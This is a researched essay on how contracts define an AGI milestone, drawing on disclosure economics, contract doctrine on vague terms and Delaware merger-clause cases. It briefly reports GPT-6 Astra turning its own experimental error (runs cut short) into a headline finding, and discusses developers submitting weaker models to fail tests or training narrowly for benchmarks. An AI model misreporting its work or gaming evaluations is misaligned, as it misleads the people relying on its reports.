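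*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version. In its model, a salesman can reveal or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot falsify any of it. He can always get a price that reflects the data by revealing everything, so he never accepts less. Buyers who understand his motives do not overpay on average, so he could get more than that price in some cases only by getting less in others, which he would refuse to do. The outcome is therefore full disclosure.

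Suppose a contract pays the developer when a model scores 80 on an agreed test. A developer with a score of 85 will disclose it, so the counterparty can take silence to mean that no model has passed. If reaching 80 instead imposes a burden on the developer, one with a score of 60 would want to prove it, so the counterparty should suspect a silent developer of having passed.

The argument is much weaker for burdens in practice, because low scores are easy to produce. A developer can't easily fake a pass on a secure test, but it can deliberately fail one by submitting an older model or giving its best model poor instructions. A low score shows that the developer's models are weak only if the counterparty knows that the developer tested its best model and tried to do well.

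The reasoning also works only if someone can check the claims. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which can be checked, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't verify because "best" is too vague. "Human-level" is vague in the same way. Milgrom adds that his buyer must be able to detect concealment, which in effect means verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". A counterparty can't do this if it doesn't know how many models the developer has trained or how many tests it has run. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, Milgrom's salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer choosing ten of its fifty test results to show would likewise pick the most favourable.

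The counterparty can infer even less from silence when it is unsure whether the developer knows the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that the chain of inferences breaks down in that case, because an informed speaker who keeps quiet looks the same as an ignorant one. A developer facing a burden therefore has a reason not to run the decisive test. The developer can no longer plead ignorance if the contract requires testing on a fixed schedule.

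People may infer too little from silence, even when it should be revealing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they had not been told, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. A large company with good lawyers might be warier than participants in a simple game, but a company that signs only one AGI clause doesn't get repeated feedback either.

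Unlike a buyer who can refuse to pay the apple seller for a box that might be empty, a counterparty that suspects its partner of hiding a milestone has little recourse unless the contract lets it demand a determination or treats a refusal to test as a pass.

### Claims that nobody can check

The theory of unverifiable statements starts with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). It studies a better-informed sender who can say anything without penalty to a receiver, who then makes a decision. If the sender's and receiver's interests differ somewhat, the sender can credibly convey only a rough range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

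Wolitzky (2024) sets out the standard example in *Lecture 4*, and it fits a developer's progress reports. Suppose capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the counterparty wants to match its investment to the true level. The developer wants it to invest as if capability were 0.1 higher. The counterparty could not rely on precise reports, because the developer would inflate them. Solving Wolitzky's equations for this case gives two credible messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the counterparty to invest as if capability were 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.3 would prefer an investment of 0.4, midway between the two, so it has no reason to favour either message. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible.

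A declaration under a release or payment trigger is a harder case because the developer wants the answer to be yes whether or not it has reached the milestone. Wolitzky notes that a statement conveys nothing when the sender loses nothing by making it and always wants the same one of two answers. A bare announcement of AGI by a company that gains $20 billion from it is therefore almost no evidence of AGI. Any information has to come from what the company would lose by making a false claim, or from someone who checks the claim.

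Such costs make claims more informative but not fully honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Almost every sender still exaggerates, and the receiver discounts claims accordingly, so a sender who told the truth would be underestimated. As this cost rises, senders exaggerate less and their messages reveal more, but some of the most capable senders always make the same highest claims, so the receiver can't tell them apart. K has a similar role in the model of declarations, but it depends on losing the dispute rather than on the size of the lie.

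### Paying for verification

If the other party's reports are unreliable, the counterparty can pay for an audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analyses a contract in which only one party knows how an investment turned out, unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the outcome, because the informed party would always report whatever result let it pay least. The best contract with predictable audits resembles a loan. The borrower pays a fixed amount when the project does well, and is audited only when it reports that the project has done badly and asks to pay less.

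Claims about a capability trigger should be checked when they benefit the party making them. If the trigger releases the developer from an obligation or entitles it to a payment, this means testing the model when the developer declares that the trigger has been met, which may happen only once. If the trigger imposes a burden on the developer, checking takes more work, because the developer benefits from claiming that the trigger has not been met, and it implicitly makes that claim every day it stays silent.

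Random audits can lower the cost. Townsend shows that they can do better than checking every suspicious claim, because the threat of an audit may be enough to keep reports honest. In the earlier burden example, if exposure brings a total loss of $30 billion, the probability of an audit that always finds the truth would have to be above two thirds. If the total loss were $100 billion, a probability just over 20% would be enough. Audits can be less frequent when the contract can credibly impose a larger loss.

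Townsend also assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error. But when a milestone is as vague as "human-level ability", a more thorough audit may cost more without settling whether the milestone has been met.

### Changing the pace of development

In Townsend's model, the borrower can lie about the investment's return but can't alter it. Townsend contrasts this with models by other economists in which the result depends partly on what the informed party does. An AI developer is in both positions, since it reports on its AI models and decides how quickly to improve them.

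Suppose crossing a threshold would bring the developer $12 billion in extra profit but also a $20 billion burden. If the chance of exposure is 20% and exposure costs $30 billion in all, the developer gains by building the model and hiding it, because the expected loss of $6 billion is less than the profit. If better monitoring raises the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected loss becomes $15 billion, and the developer does best by stopping short of the threshold. Its reports are then true, but the counterparty still receives nothing because the threshold is never crossed.

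A payment trigger can speed up development instead. A developer that will lose a $20 billion payment if it misses a deadline may spend $10 billion rushing a model that would otherwise be worth $5 billion to it. It might skip safety tests to save time, or train the model narrowly for the test named in the contract. A model trained that way can pass honestly and still lack the general capability the counterparty wanted, and audits do not help with this, the overspending or the skipped safety tests.

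### Repeated dealing and reputation

A developer that cheats one partner may lose business with that partner and with others. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modelled how this risk can discourage cheating. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from future prices above marginal cost.

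If a relationship earns the developer $3 billion a year indefinitely, it is worth $30 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. That is more than the $20 billion jump, so a developer that was sure to lose the relationship by lying would tell the truth. With only four years left, the relationship is worth about $9.5 billion, which is too little to protect the counterparty. The threat of losing it also deters lying less if the lie is hard to detect, or if other customers can't tell a dishonest declaration from an honest disagreement about what AGI means.

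Reputation matters most where claims are hard to check. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never deal again, because a seller then has the most to gain by misleading. He still found that the seller would disclose everything, because the buyer could verify the claims. Claims about a vague capability trigger cannot be verified in this way, so the counterparty has to rely more on the developer's wish for future business.

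That wish may be weakest when the milestone is near. A release trigger can end the relationship whose profits gave the developer a reason to be honest, and a developer that believes it is about to build AGI may expect to need its old partners less. Triggers that impose burdens have one advantage here, because a developer that hides a milestone from its counterparty must usually also hide it from customers and investors, the people it would most like to tell.

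## What a vague milestone changes

In the model of declarations, much depends on q, the chance that a court or panel upholds the developer's claim. How unclear wording changes q depends on whether the term is vague, ambiguous or impossible to verify.

A vague term has borderline cases. A chess program clearly doesn't outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and a system that did every job better than people clearly would, but nobody can say exactly where between them the term starts to apply. Suppose a court's chance of accepting a declaration, q, rises steadily from zero when a model beats people at 30% of work to certainty at 70%. In the earlier example, declaring paid once q passed 24%, which here happens at just under 40% of work. The developer would therefore declare before the model outperformed people at most work. If the contract set a measurable line at 50%, a declaration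 at 40% would fail.

An ambiguous term has two meanings, each of which may be clear. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), an English case, the parties agreed on cotton from the ship *Peerless*, but two ships of that name were leaving Bombay months apart. An AI contract could have the same problem if it set a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the AI must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. If the contract didn't name a harness, q would be the chance that the court preferred the second set-up, and further testing of the model would not change it. The drafters could have prevented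 this dispute with one sentence naming the harness. They would also need to specify the version of the test, since *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

A fact can also be clear but impossible for a court to verify. Suppose a licence ends when any model, released or not, scores 90% on a named test, and the only record of the run is on the developer's servers. If the court doesn't trust that record, q depends on who carries the burden of proof. A true declaration and a false one then have about the same chance of success, so a penalty for losing deters both equally. Courts can reduce the problem by ordering the developer to hand over documents and by drawing conclusions against it if it has destroyed them.

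### When a term is too indefinite to enforce

A court won't enforce a promise if it can't tell what would break it. Under the Restatement, the terms must give a basis for finding a breach and choosing a remedy. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), New York's highest court refused to enforce an employer's promise to pay a draftsman a "fair share" of profits because it couldn't work out the share. Judges are reluctant to refuse enforcement on this ground, especially when both sides have been performing the contract for years, and courts regularly enforce terms as loose as "best efforts" and "material adverse effect".

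The 2019 definition of AGI would probably survive a challenge for indefiniteness. A court could at least say that GPT-3 fell short of it, and could end a licence without having to calculate anything. If a court did find the trigger too indefinite, it would more likely drop that term than undo a contract worth billions. The licence would then continue, just as it would if the developer trying to escape it had lost.

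Once a court accepts that a term is enforceable, it has to decide what the term means. It starts with the text and may then consider how the trade uses the words and what the parties said while negotiating. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a Swiss buyer ordered "chicken", received old stewing hens, and argued that the word meant young birds fit for frying. The judge considered the contract, the parties' cables, evidence from poultry traders and government regulations, and found support for both meanings. The buyer lost because it had the burden of proof.

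A dispute over AGI could easily end the same way. To rely on trade usage, a party has to show that people in the trade regularly use the word in the sense it claims. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The companies' own leaders would make poor witnesses for a settled meaning. Nadella called a self-declared AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*. The Daily Star reports that he preferred to look for 10% growth in the world economy. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025.

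Negotiating history might help more, because OpenAI had explained publicly why it wanted the limit. But the parties can control how much of that history a court considers. The contract scholar George Triantis explained in Marquette Lawyer (2015) that a merger clause, which makes the written document the whole agreement, can exclude earlier communications, while standard industry wording brings in industry usage. Kraus and Scott's *Contract Design and the Structure of Contractual Intent*, however, describes a second stage at which courts can override formal terms to match what the parties intended. A judge who took that approach might decide that OpenAI meant to keep economically powerful technology out of the licence, and give little weight to a model's test scores.

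### The case for leaving the milestone vague

Triantis (2002), in *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms*, questioned contract theorists' earlier assumption that parties avoid terms that are costly to enforce. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, argue that the choice of wording determines whether parties spend more on drafting or on litigation. A precise term costs more to draft because the parties must choose in advance which facts will count as evidence of performance. A vague term leaves that choice to litigation, when the parties know what has happened. If a precise test would cost $5 million to design, while a vague term has a 2% chance of causing a lawsuit that costs $100 million, the vague term costs $2 million on average. Scott and Triantis add that the parties can reduce the cost of vague terms further by agreeing on the burden and standard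 of proof.

The first half of this argument fits AI well. Nobody in 2019 could have written a lasting test for AGI. By January 2021, models from Microsoft and Google had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a prominent test of language understanding published in 2019. Under a contract that used this score, AGI would have counted as within reach almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

The vague term saves money only if a lawsuit is unlikely, but a developer that is spending billions to reach the milestone will probably raise the question of whether it has been met sooner or later. If the chance of a $100 million lawsuit is 50%, the vague term costs $50 million on average, ten times as much as designing the test.

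Under the decision tree in Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, a drafter might still choose a vague term. The tree favours precision for a provision that is central to the performance the parties intend, as an AGI trigger is. But the drafter first considers whether vagueness would give them a strategic advantage, and whether precise wording would contain serious errors or let the other side get around it. In 2019, OpenAI could have seen an advantage in vagueness because its own board would apply the definition. Microsoft had no such advantage, but it could have worried that OpenAI might train a model to pass a precise test. Thomas allows a vague term with precise illustrations as a compromise for that concern.

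When Musk sued OpenAI over the Microsoft partnership, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought it "wild" that a jury might have to define AGI. Judges and juries do decide technical disputes, such as patent cases, by listening to opposing experts, and they wouldn't have to understand how a model works to compare its output with a person's. But the experts might agree about the output and still disagree about whether it amounts to AGI. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. A definition based on task performance could support the claim. Definitions based on a full range of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns, did not support it, and the economic definition couldn't settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A court would have to choose among these definitions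 before it could use the test results.

Choi and Triantis see a benefit in the cost of litigation, which they call an information screen. A party with a weak claim may not pay to go to court, so the decision to sue is some evidence that the claim is good. In the earlier example, a declaration gains $20 billion if it succeeds and loses $5 billion if it fails. A true declaration has a 50% chance of success and a false one has a 30% chance, so they are worth an average of $7.5 billion and $2.5 billion before the cost of the dispute. The dispute would have to cost between those two amounts to deter only the false declaration, and that is far more than any likely legal bill.

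In general, the width of that range is the difference between the two chances multiplied by J + K. Vagueness narrows the range by bringing the two chances closer together. If they were only five percentage points apart, the range would be $1.25 billion wide, and the drafters would be unlikely to hit it. In a contract a thousandth the size, a lawsuit costing $5 million would screen out the false claim, so the theory may well hold for ordinary software licences. For the largest AI contracts, the fear of disclosing internal messages probably screens out false claims better than the expense of a lawsuit does.

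Another argument for vagueness is that it can give a party useful discretion. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Sanga (2017) argues that when part of one party's performance is unverifiable, the best contract may give the other party discretion over its own performance. For example, a counterparty that cannot verify what a developer has built might keep the right to reduce its funding without giving a reason. The 2019 contract, as the press described it, did the reverse by giving discretion to the party with the hidden information. It's hard to defend that arrangement with this theory, although OpenAI could defend it by pointing to its mission.

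### Four ways to define the milestone

Defining the milestone as a share of economically valuable work comes closer than the other usual definitions to what most people care about, but someone has to decide which work counts. Aguilera Briones, using OpenAI's charter as the example, rates this definition as only partly specified on all five of the paper's criteria, including which people the system must be compared with. Benchmark designers also disagree about which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose 206 tasks from eleven fields, such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately left out government and real estate. They want to measure the fields where the best models will matter most, and they criticise tests that choose fields by their share of the economy. Their approach is reasonable for tracking progress, but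 a model could pass a test like theirs and be of little use to most employers.

A capable system could also miss this milestone because of its own success. When AI makes a kind of work almost free, that work becomes a smaller part of "economically valuable work" measured at current prices. The work that remains valuable is whatever AI still does badly. Drafters could avoid this by using a list of jobs and wages fixed on the day of signing.

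Profit is easier to measure than ability but only loosely related to it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, largely by selling advertising, and no one took that as a sign of AGI. *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, in The Decoder, cites The Information's reporting that the Microsoft contract required profit in addition to the ability test. If so, a product that was merely popular would not qualify. But a system could also pass the ability test and still miss the milestone because it had not earned enough. At the time, OpenAI expected no annual profit before 2029. Competition could hold prices close to cost for years after that, and a developer that used its best model only for its own research would earn nothing from it directly.

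Scores on a battery of tests come closest to a number that both sides can check. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, long-term memory and hearing, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that equal weights let strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Under a contract with a 90% threshold, a system could therefore qualify even if it cannot store new long-term memories. A 100% threshold would prevent this, but it would also exclude a system that is excellent overall but slightly weak at hearing, as well as a well-educated person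 who is deaf.

The choice of tests also matters. GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the broad Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below a model from Anthropic. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, ARC Prize itself warns that a full score on its test does not prove AGI.

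Experts can consider things a formula leaves out, such as whether the developer trained the model for the test. But they also apply their own definitions of the milestone. A panel that cares about finished work might accept a model that a panel of psychologists would reject for its poor memory, so whoever chooses the panel partly determines the verdict. A good demonstration could win over a panel even if the model is unreliable in daily use. A panel used to rapid progress could make the opposite mistake and ask for more each year. The Decoder found no published criteria that would have guarded the 2025 panel against either error.

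### GPT-6 Astra under the 2019 wording

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the contract's 2019 definition of AGI because intelligent people disagreed about whether it was AGI. The definition required "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as reported by techyes. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the model as the likely start of AGI. The test is hypothetical because the April amendment had already removed OpenAI's financial reason to declare AGI.

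"Work" may mean everything people are paid to do, or only what they do on a computer. Astra can't nurse a patient or repair a roof. If computer work made up 60% of all wages, Astra would have to beat people at five sixths of it to reach half of the total, but at only half of it if nothing else counted as work.

The meaning of "outperforms" depends on whom Astra has to beat. Astra is far better than an adult picked at random at writing software or analysing a company's accounts, but people who do these jobs for a living are harder to beat. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and graded them by the standards they apply to employees. Astra met 65% of the requirements, level with the best model tested, but Epoch would have rejected or revised its work on every task. In November, Hong (2026)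 found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Astra's successor, met the employee standard. Astra has a better case if price counts as performance, since Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a fully capable AI engineer for less than $6 an hour.

"Most" normally means more than half. OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, one of the tests that Kan and colleagues criticise for choosing fields by their place in the wider economy. That criticism would help OpenAI in court, because the contract is also about the wider economy. But a score above 50% doesn't show that a model beats people at more than half of the work. In Epoch's results, for example, Astra met most of the requirements but produced no task that Epoch would have accepted unchanged.

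Astra qualifies as "highly autonomous" on a loose reading. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while working for about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It would not meet a stricter reading that required work nobody has to check. In one of Epoch's experiments, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

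| Term | Reading that helps a "yes" | Reading that gives or favours "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks done on a computer | All paid work, including physical jobs |
| Outperforms | Beats an average adult, or costs less | Beats people who do the job for a living |
| Most | Scores above 50% on a broad test | Wins at jobs that earn more than half of wages |
| Highly autonomous | Works for long periods without help | Finishes the job without anyone checking it |

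Astra probably meets the definition if a court takes the lenient reading of all four terms. On present evidence, it would fail if the court counted physical work, compared it with professionals or required it to work unsupervised. The strict reading of "most" leaves the answer open, because nobody has measured Astra against people across enough jobs. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks, according to EconoTimes (2026). Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, so they don't cover enough jobs to settle the question.

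*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) concluded that the public evidence didn't yet show superiority at most economically valuable work. A court would probably agree if it decided the matter afresh and OpenAI carried the burden of proof. A company that pays for a licence would naturally take "humans" to mean the people who now do the work, and a judge is unlikely to accept four lenient readings in a row. If the court instead deferred to the board's honest judgement, as it would to the Restatement's architect, the vagueness that would otherwise hurt OpenAI would protect the board's decision.

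## How courts decide whether a material adverse change has occurred

When a buyer tries to escape a merger under a MAC clause, the judge hears both sides' evidence and decides whether the target company's troubles fit a vague description, often with billions of dollars at stake. The judge does not defer to the buyer, whereas a court that deferred to a developer's board would ask only whether the board was honest. Six decisions of the Delaware Court of Chancery, where judges sit without a jury, illustrate this process. The judge found a material adverse change in only one of them.

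### The three layers of a MAC clause

A 2017 contract to sell Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, to the German company Fresenius contains a typical material adverse change clause. In the court's decision on that sale, *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, Laster (2018) quotes the clause in full and explains what each part does.

The first part of the clause is a general, circular definition. It defines a material adverse effect as anything that "has a material adverse effect" on the company's business, results or financial condition. If the clause contained nothing else, the seller would bear the risk of every serious setback before closing.

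The second layer is a list of exceptions that moves some of this risk to the buyer. The buyer must still complete the purchase if the harm comes from the wider economy, the industry, a change in the law, a war, a pandemic or the announcement of the merger. A fall in the share price or a missed forecast does not count as a material adverse change, although its cause may.

The third layer is an exception to the second. If a recession, war or pandemic hurts the target more than other companies in its industry, the court may count the extra harm toward a material adverse change. Suppose a recession cuts profits by 10% across the industry and by 50% at the target. The buyer can rely only on the extra 40 percentage points.

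After all three layers, the seller keeps the risks of its own business, such as a defective product or the loss of a big customer. Scholars whom Laster cites consider this efficient, because the seller can prevent such problems more cheaply than the buyer and has a better idea of how likely they are.

In *Understanding MACs*, Gilson and Schwartz (2005) explain the clause by its effect on the seller's behaviour between signing and closing. Suppose a company's owners have agreed to sell it for $1 billion. They could spend $5 million on repairs that would remove a 10% chance of a $200 million loss. With no MAC clause, they would receive $1 billion either way, so they would skip the repairs and leave the risk to the buyer. With a clause, the buyer could walk away after the loss and leave them with a company worth $800 million. Skipping the repairs would then cost the owners $20 million on average,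 so they would make the repairs.

The exceptions fit the same theory. Owners can't prevent a recession, so making them bear that risk would not make them more careful. It would only let a buyer who regretted the price back out. Gilson and Schwartz found the theory consistent with actual merger contracts, though they called those results preliminary.

Macias (2009), in *Risk Allocation and Flexibility in Acquisitions*, found that contracts with more exceptions to the material adverse change clause offered the target a lower premium and were less likely to be renegotiated or terminated. Sellers may have accepted the lower premium in return for greater certainty, but deals with many exceptions may also differ in other ways.

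### A large and lasting loss

In the leading case, Tyson Foods, the largest American chicken producer, agreed to buy the beef and pork company IBP for $4.7 billion after a hotly contested auction, according to the Federalist Society. In early 2001 severe winter weather hurt both companies, IBP's quarterly earnings fell by 64%, and Tyson tried to withdraw. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine ordered Tyson to complete the merger.

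Strine wrote that a "short-term hiccup in earnings" should not be enough. The harm had to threaten the target's earning power for a long time, as a reasonable long-term buyer would see it. He admitted that he was torn. If IBP had continued at its first-quarter pace, it would have earned about $200 million that year, roughly half its recent average, and he thought a reasonable buyer would have cared about that. But IBP's results improved in the spring, and Tyson presented no expert evidence of how much value the bad quarter had destroyed.

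In 2008 the chemical company Hexion tried to leave a $10.6 billion agreement to buy its rival Huntsman. Vice Chancellor Stephen Lamb held that lasting harm is normally measured in years rather than months. He compared each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year to account for seasonal swings, and found no material adverse effect. Huntsman's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) had fallen by only 3% in 2007, and even Hexion forecast a further fall of only 11% in 2008.

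Hexion also pointed out that Huntsman was doing worse than most of its industry. Lamb held that this comparison mattered only for the exceptions, which a court considers only after finding a material adverse effect under the general definition.

Hexion argued that Huntsman should have to prove that no material adverse effect had occurred, because the absence of one was a condition of the sale. Lamb put the burden on the party asserting the effect and called it a heavy one. The law firm Perkins Coie quotes his remark that it was "not a coincidence" that Delaware courts had never found a material adverse effect in a merger case.

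The buyer's burden is "heavy" because the buyer has to prove a large and lasting loss. The court doesn't demand unusual certainty about the facts, and in Akorn's case Laster required Fresenius to prove them only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they were more likely true than not.

### Akorn's collapse and its false records

Fresenius met that burden. It had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn in a deal worth $4.75 billion, according to Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018). Akorn had grown every year from 2012 to 2016, but in the three quarters after signing, its revenue fell by 29%, 29% and 34% from a year earlier. Operating income fell by 84%, then 89%, then became a loss.

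Laster looked at the causes of the decline to decide whether it would last. Akorn's three top products had unexpected new competitors, and the company had lost an important contract. He saw no reason to expect the competitors to leave or Akorn to regain the contract.

Akorn's lawyers described these problems as "industry headwinds", which would have brought them within an exception. Laster thought the lawyers had just described Akorn's own troubles in more general terms. Even if the causes had been industry-wide, the third layer of the clause would have helped Fresenius, because analysts had cut their EBITDA forecasts for the next three years by 63% to 67% for Akorn but by only 11% to 15% for similar companies.

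Akorn also argued that Fresenius had known about the risks when it signed. This argument had some support, because Strine had described the clause as a protection against "unknown events". Laster rejected it because the contract's test was whether a harmful event had occurred, not whether the buyer could have foreseen the risk. In any case, Akorn's own managers had not expected what happened.

Fresenius had a second ground for leaving. Akorn had stated in the contract that it complied with the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fresenius could refuse to close if that statement was false enough that a material adverse effect would reasonably be expected. In late 2017 an anonymous whistleblower wrote to Fresenius about problems at Akorn, and Fresenius used its contractual right of access to investigate. It found that staff at several sites could change or delete laboratory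 data without leaving a trace. A consultant Akorn had hired ranked its failures among the three worst he had seen at more than 120 drug companies.

Some of the misconduct happened because of the merger. In August 2017 a senior quality executive approved a submission to the FDA that contained invented data about an antibiotic. Laster concluded that the executive knew the data were false. The executive did not want to withdraw the application because that would have alerted Fresenius to the problem while the sale was pending. Akorn later gave the FDA a misleading account of the incident. The MAC clause was supposed to make Akorn take better care of its business, but it also gave Akorn a reason to hide bad news until the sale closed.

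Akorn estimated that repairing its data would cost $44 million. Fresenius estimated $254 million in direct costs, plus up to $1.9 billion in value lost while Akorn suspended sales of drugs whose data it could not support. Laster settled on about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's $4.3 billion equity value at the merger price.

Neither side had offered evidence on whether 21% was enough to be material, so Laster relied mainly on the record and his own "intuition and experience", then checked the result against other figures. Investors commonly call a 20% fall in share prices a bear market. According to Macias, buyers who renegotiate after trouble specific to the target reduce the price by 15% on average. Laster warned against treating any percentage as a fixed threshold.

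The judge allowed Fresenius to back out of the merger because Akorn's business had declined, its statements about compliance were false, and it had failed to run its business normally before closing. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in December 2018.

### Why false records did not end the Channel sale

A year later, the court ordered Boston Scientific to complete its purchase of Channel Medsystems, even though Channel had also submitted false records to the FDA. Channel had one product, Cerene, a device for treating heavy menstrual bleeding, and the FDA had not yet approved it. On November 1, 2017, Boston Scientific agreed to buy Channel for up to $275 million if the FDA approved Cerene by September 30, 2019.

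Channel then discovered that its vice president of quality had stolen $2.6 million and falsified documents as part of the scheme, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Orders Acquiror To Consummate Merger* (2020). Some of those documents were in the application for Cerene. Boston Scientific terminated the agreement in May 2018. The FDA approved the device in March 2019, six months before the deadline.

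Chancellor Andre Bouchard agreed that the fraud had made several of Channel's statements in the contract false. But Boston Scientific had to show that these false statements would reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect, and the company failed to do so. The FDA had accepted Channel's plan for correcting the problem, as Sherry (2020) explains in *Court forces merger between Boston Scientific and Channel Medsystems*. Bouchard dismissed the buyer's fears of lawsuits and bad publicity as "little more than unsubstantiated speculation", BloombergQuint reported.

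Akorn and Channel had both made promises about their records that turned out to be false, and at both companies a senior quality executive was responsible for false data. The courts reached different decisions because they considered how much harm the false statements would do. At Channel, the problem came from one dishonest executive, and the company could correct the documents for a single device. At Akorn, the failures affected several sites and cast doubt on the data behind drugs already on sale.

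Bouchard found that Channel had been "transparent" with both the FDA and Boston Scientific. Akorn, by contrast, misled the FDA, and somebody erased a database at one of its plants during an inspection in August 2018. By then Akorn had received no approvals for new generic drugs since early May, although many were overdue.

Channel's candour probably mattered mainly because it helped the FDA reach a decision. Once the FDA had accepted the repair plan, Bouchard had a neutral expert's view of whether the problem was curable. Laster, by contrast, had to estimate the damage from forecasts that were more than $2 billion apart.

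### Regret and pretext

A buyer that regrets a deal may exaggerate a setback, so judges look at whether it believed its own claim. The law firm Katten points out that Tyson did not mention a material adverse effect when it formally told IBP that it was terminating their agreement. Tyson raised that argument in litigation.

Hexion hired a financial adviser to give an opinion that the company formed by its merger with Huntsman would be insolvent, then published the opinion before discussing its concerns with Huntsman, according to M&Litigation Commentary's *Hexion v. Huntsman; Vice Chancellor Lamb Hammers Hexion* (2008). Vice Chancellor Lamb found that Hexion had "knowingly and intentionally" broken its promises to help complete the merger, so the contract's $325 million cap on damages did not apply. He ordered Hexion to carry out those promises, including the ones about financing.

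Fresenius may have had regrets too. Laster wrote that there was "some evidence" of buyer's remorse. For about a week in February 2018, the company pursued a strategy for antitrust approval that would have broken its promises to Akorn, before abandoning it. But Fresenius had also asked Akorn to explain the falling sales, continued to work on the merger while it investigated, and offered to extend the deadline. Since the harm to Akorn was real, Laster held that Fresenius could terminate the merger under the terms it had negotiated.

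A buyer's regret by itself therefore doesn't defeat a valid claim. It makes the judge more sceptical of a weak one, and it can lead the buyer to break its promise to work towards closing. Bouchard found that Boston Scientific had broken its promise to use commercially reasonable efforts to complete the merger.

An AI developer that declares a milestone just as its contract becomes inconvenient would invite the same suspicion. If internal messages showed that nobody at the company believed the declaration, the developer would resemble Tyson or Hexion. If it had reached the milestone but declared it purely for money, Fresenius's case would give it a good defense, at least if it had kept its other promises.

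### Two pandemic cases and the prevention doctrine

A buyer can fail to prove a material adverse effect and still get out of the deal under another term of the contract. In *AB Stable v. MAPS* (2020), the buyer had agreed before the COVID-19 pandemic to pay $5.8 billion for a group of hotels. The MAC clause had an exception for "natural disasters or calamities", but not specifically for pandemics. Laster, again the judge, held that the exception covered COVID-19, so the collapse in business did not release the buyer.

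The seller had also promised to keep running the hotels normally, "consistent with past practice in all material respects". When the pandemic arrived, the seller closed some hotels and laid off or furloughed more than 5,000 employees, according to Morris James (2022). It did not get the buyer's consent or give advance notice. Laster accepted that these were reasonable responses to the pandemic but found them inconsistent with past practice. The buyer could therefore abandon the purchase, and it recovered its deposit and $3.685 million in expenses. On appeal, the seller argued that this reading of the promise contradicted the MAC clause, according to *Busted Deals* (2021). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld Laster's decision in December 2021.

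In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021), the investment firm Kohlberg had agreed to buy the cake-decoration supplier DecoPac for $550 million. DecoPac's sales dropped sharply when the pandemic began. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Delaware Chancery's Rejection of MAE Claim* (2021) explains that sales recovered in the two weeks before Kohlberg terminated the agreement, and that forecasts showed no lasting decline. Kathaleen McCormick, then a vice chancellor, found no material adverse effect and added that an exception would have applied in any case.

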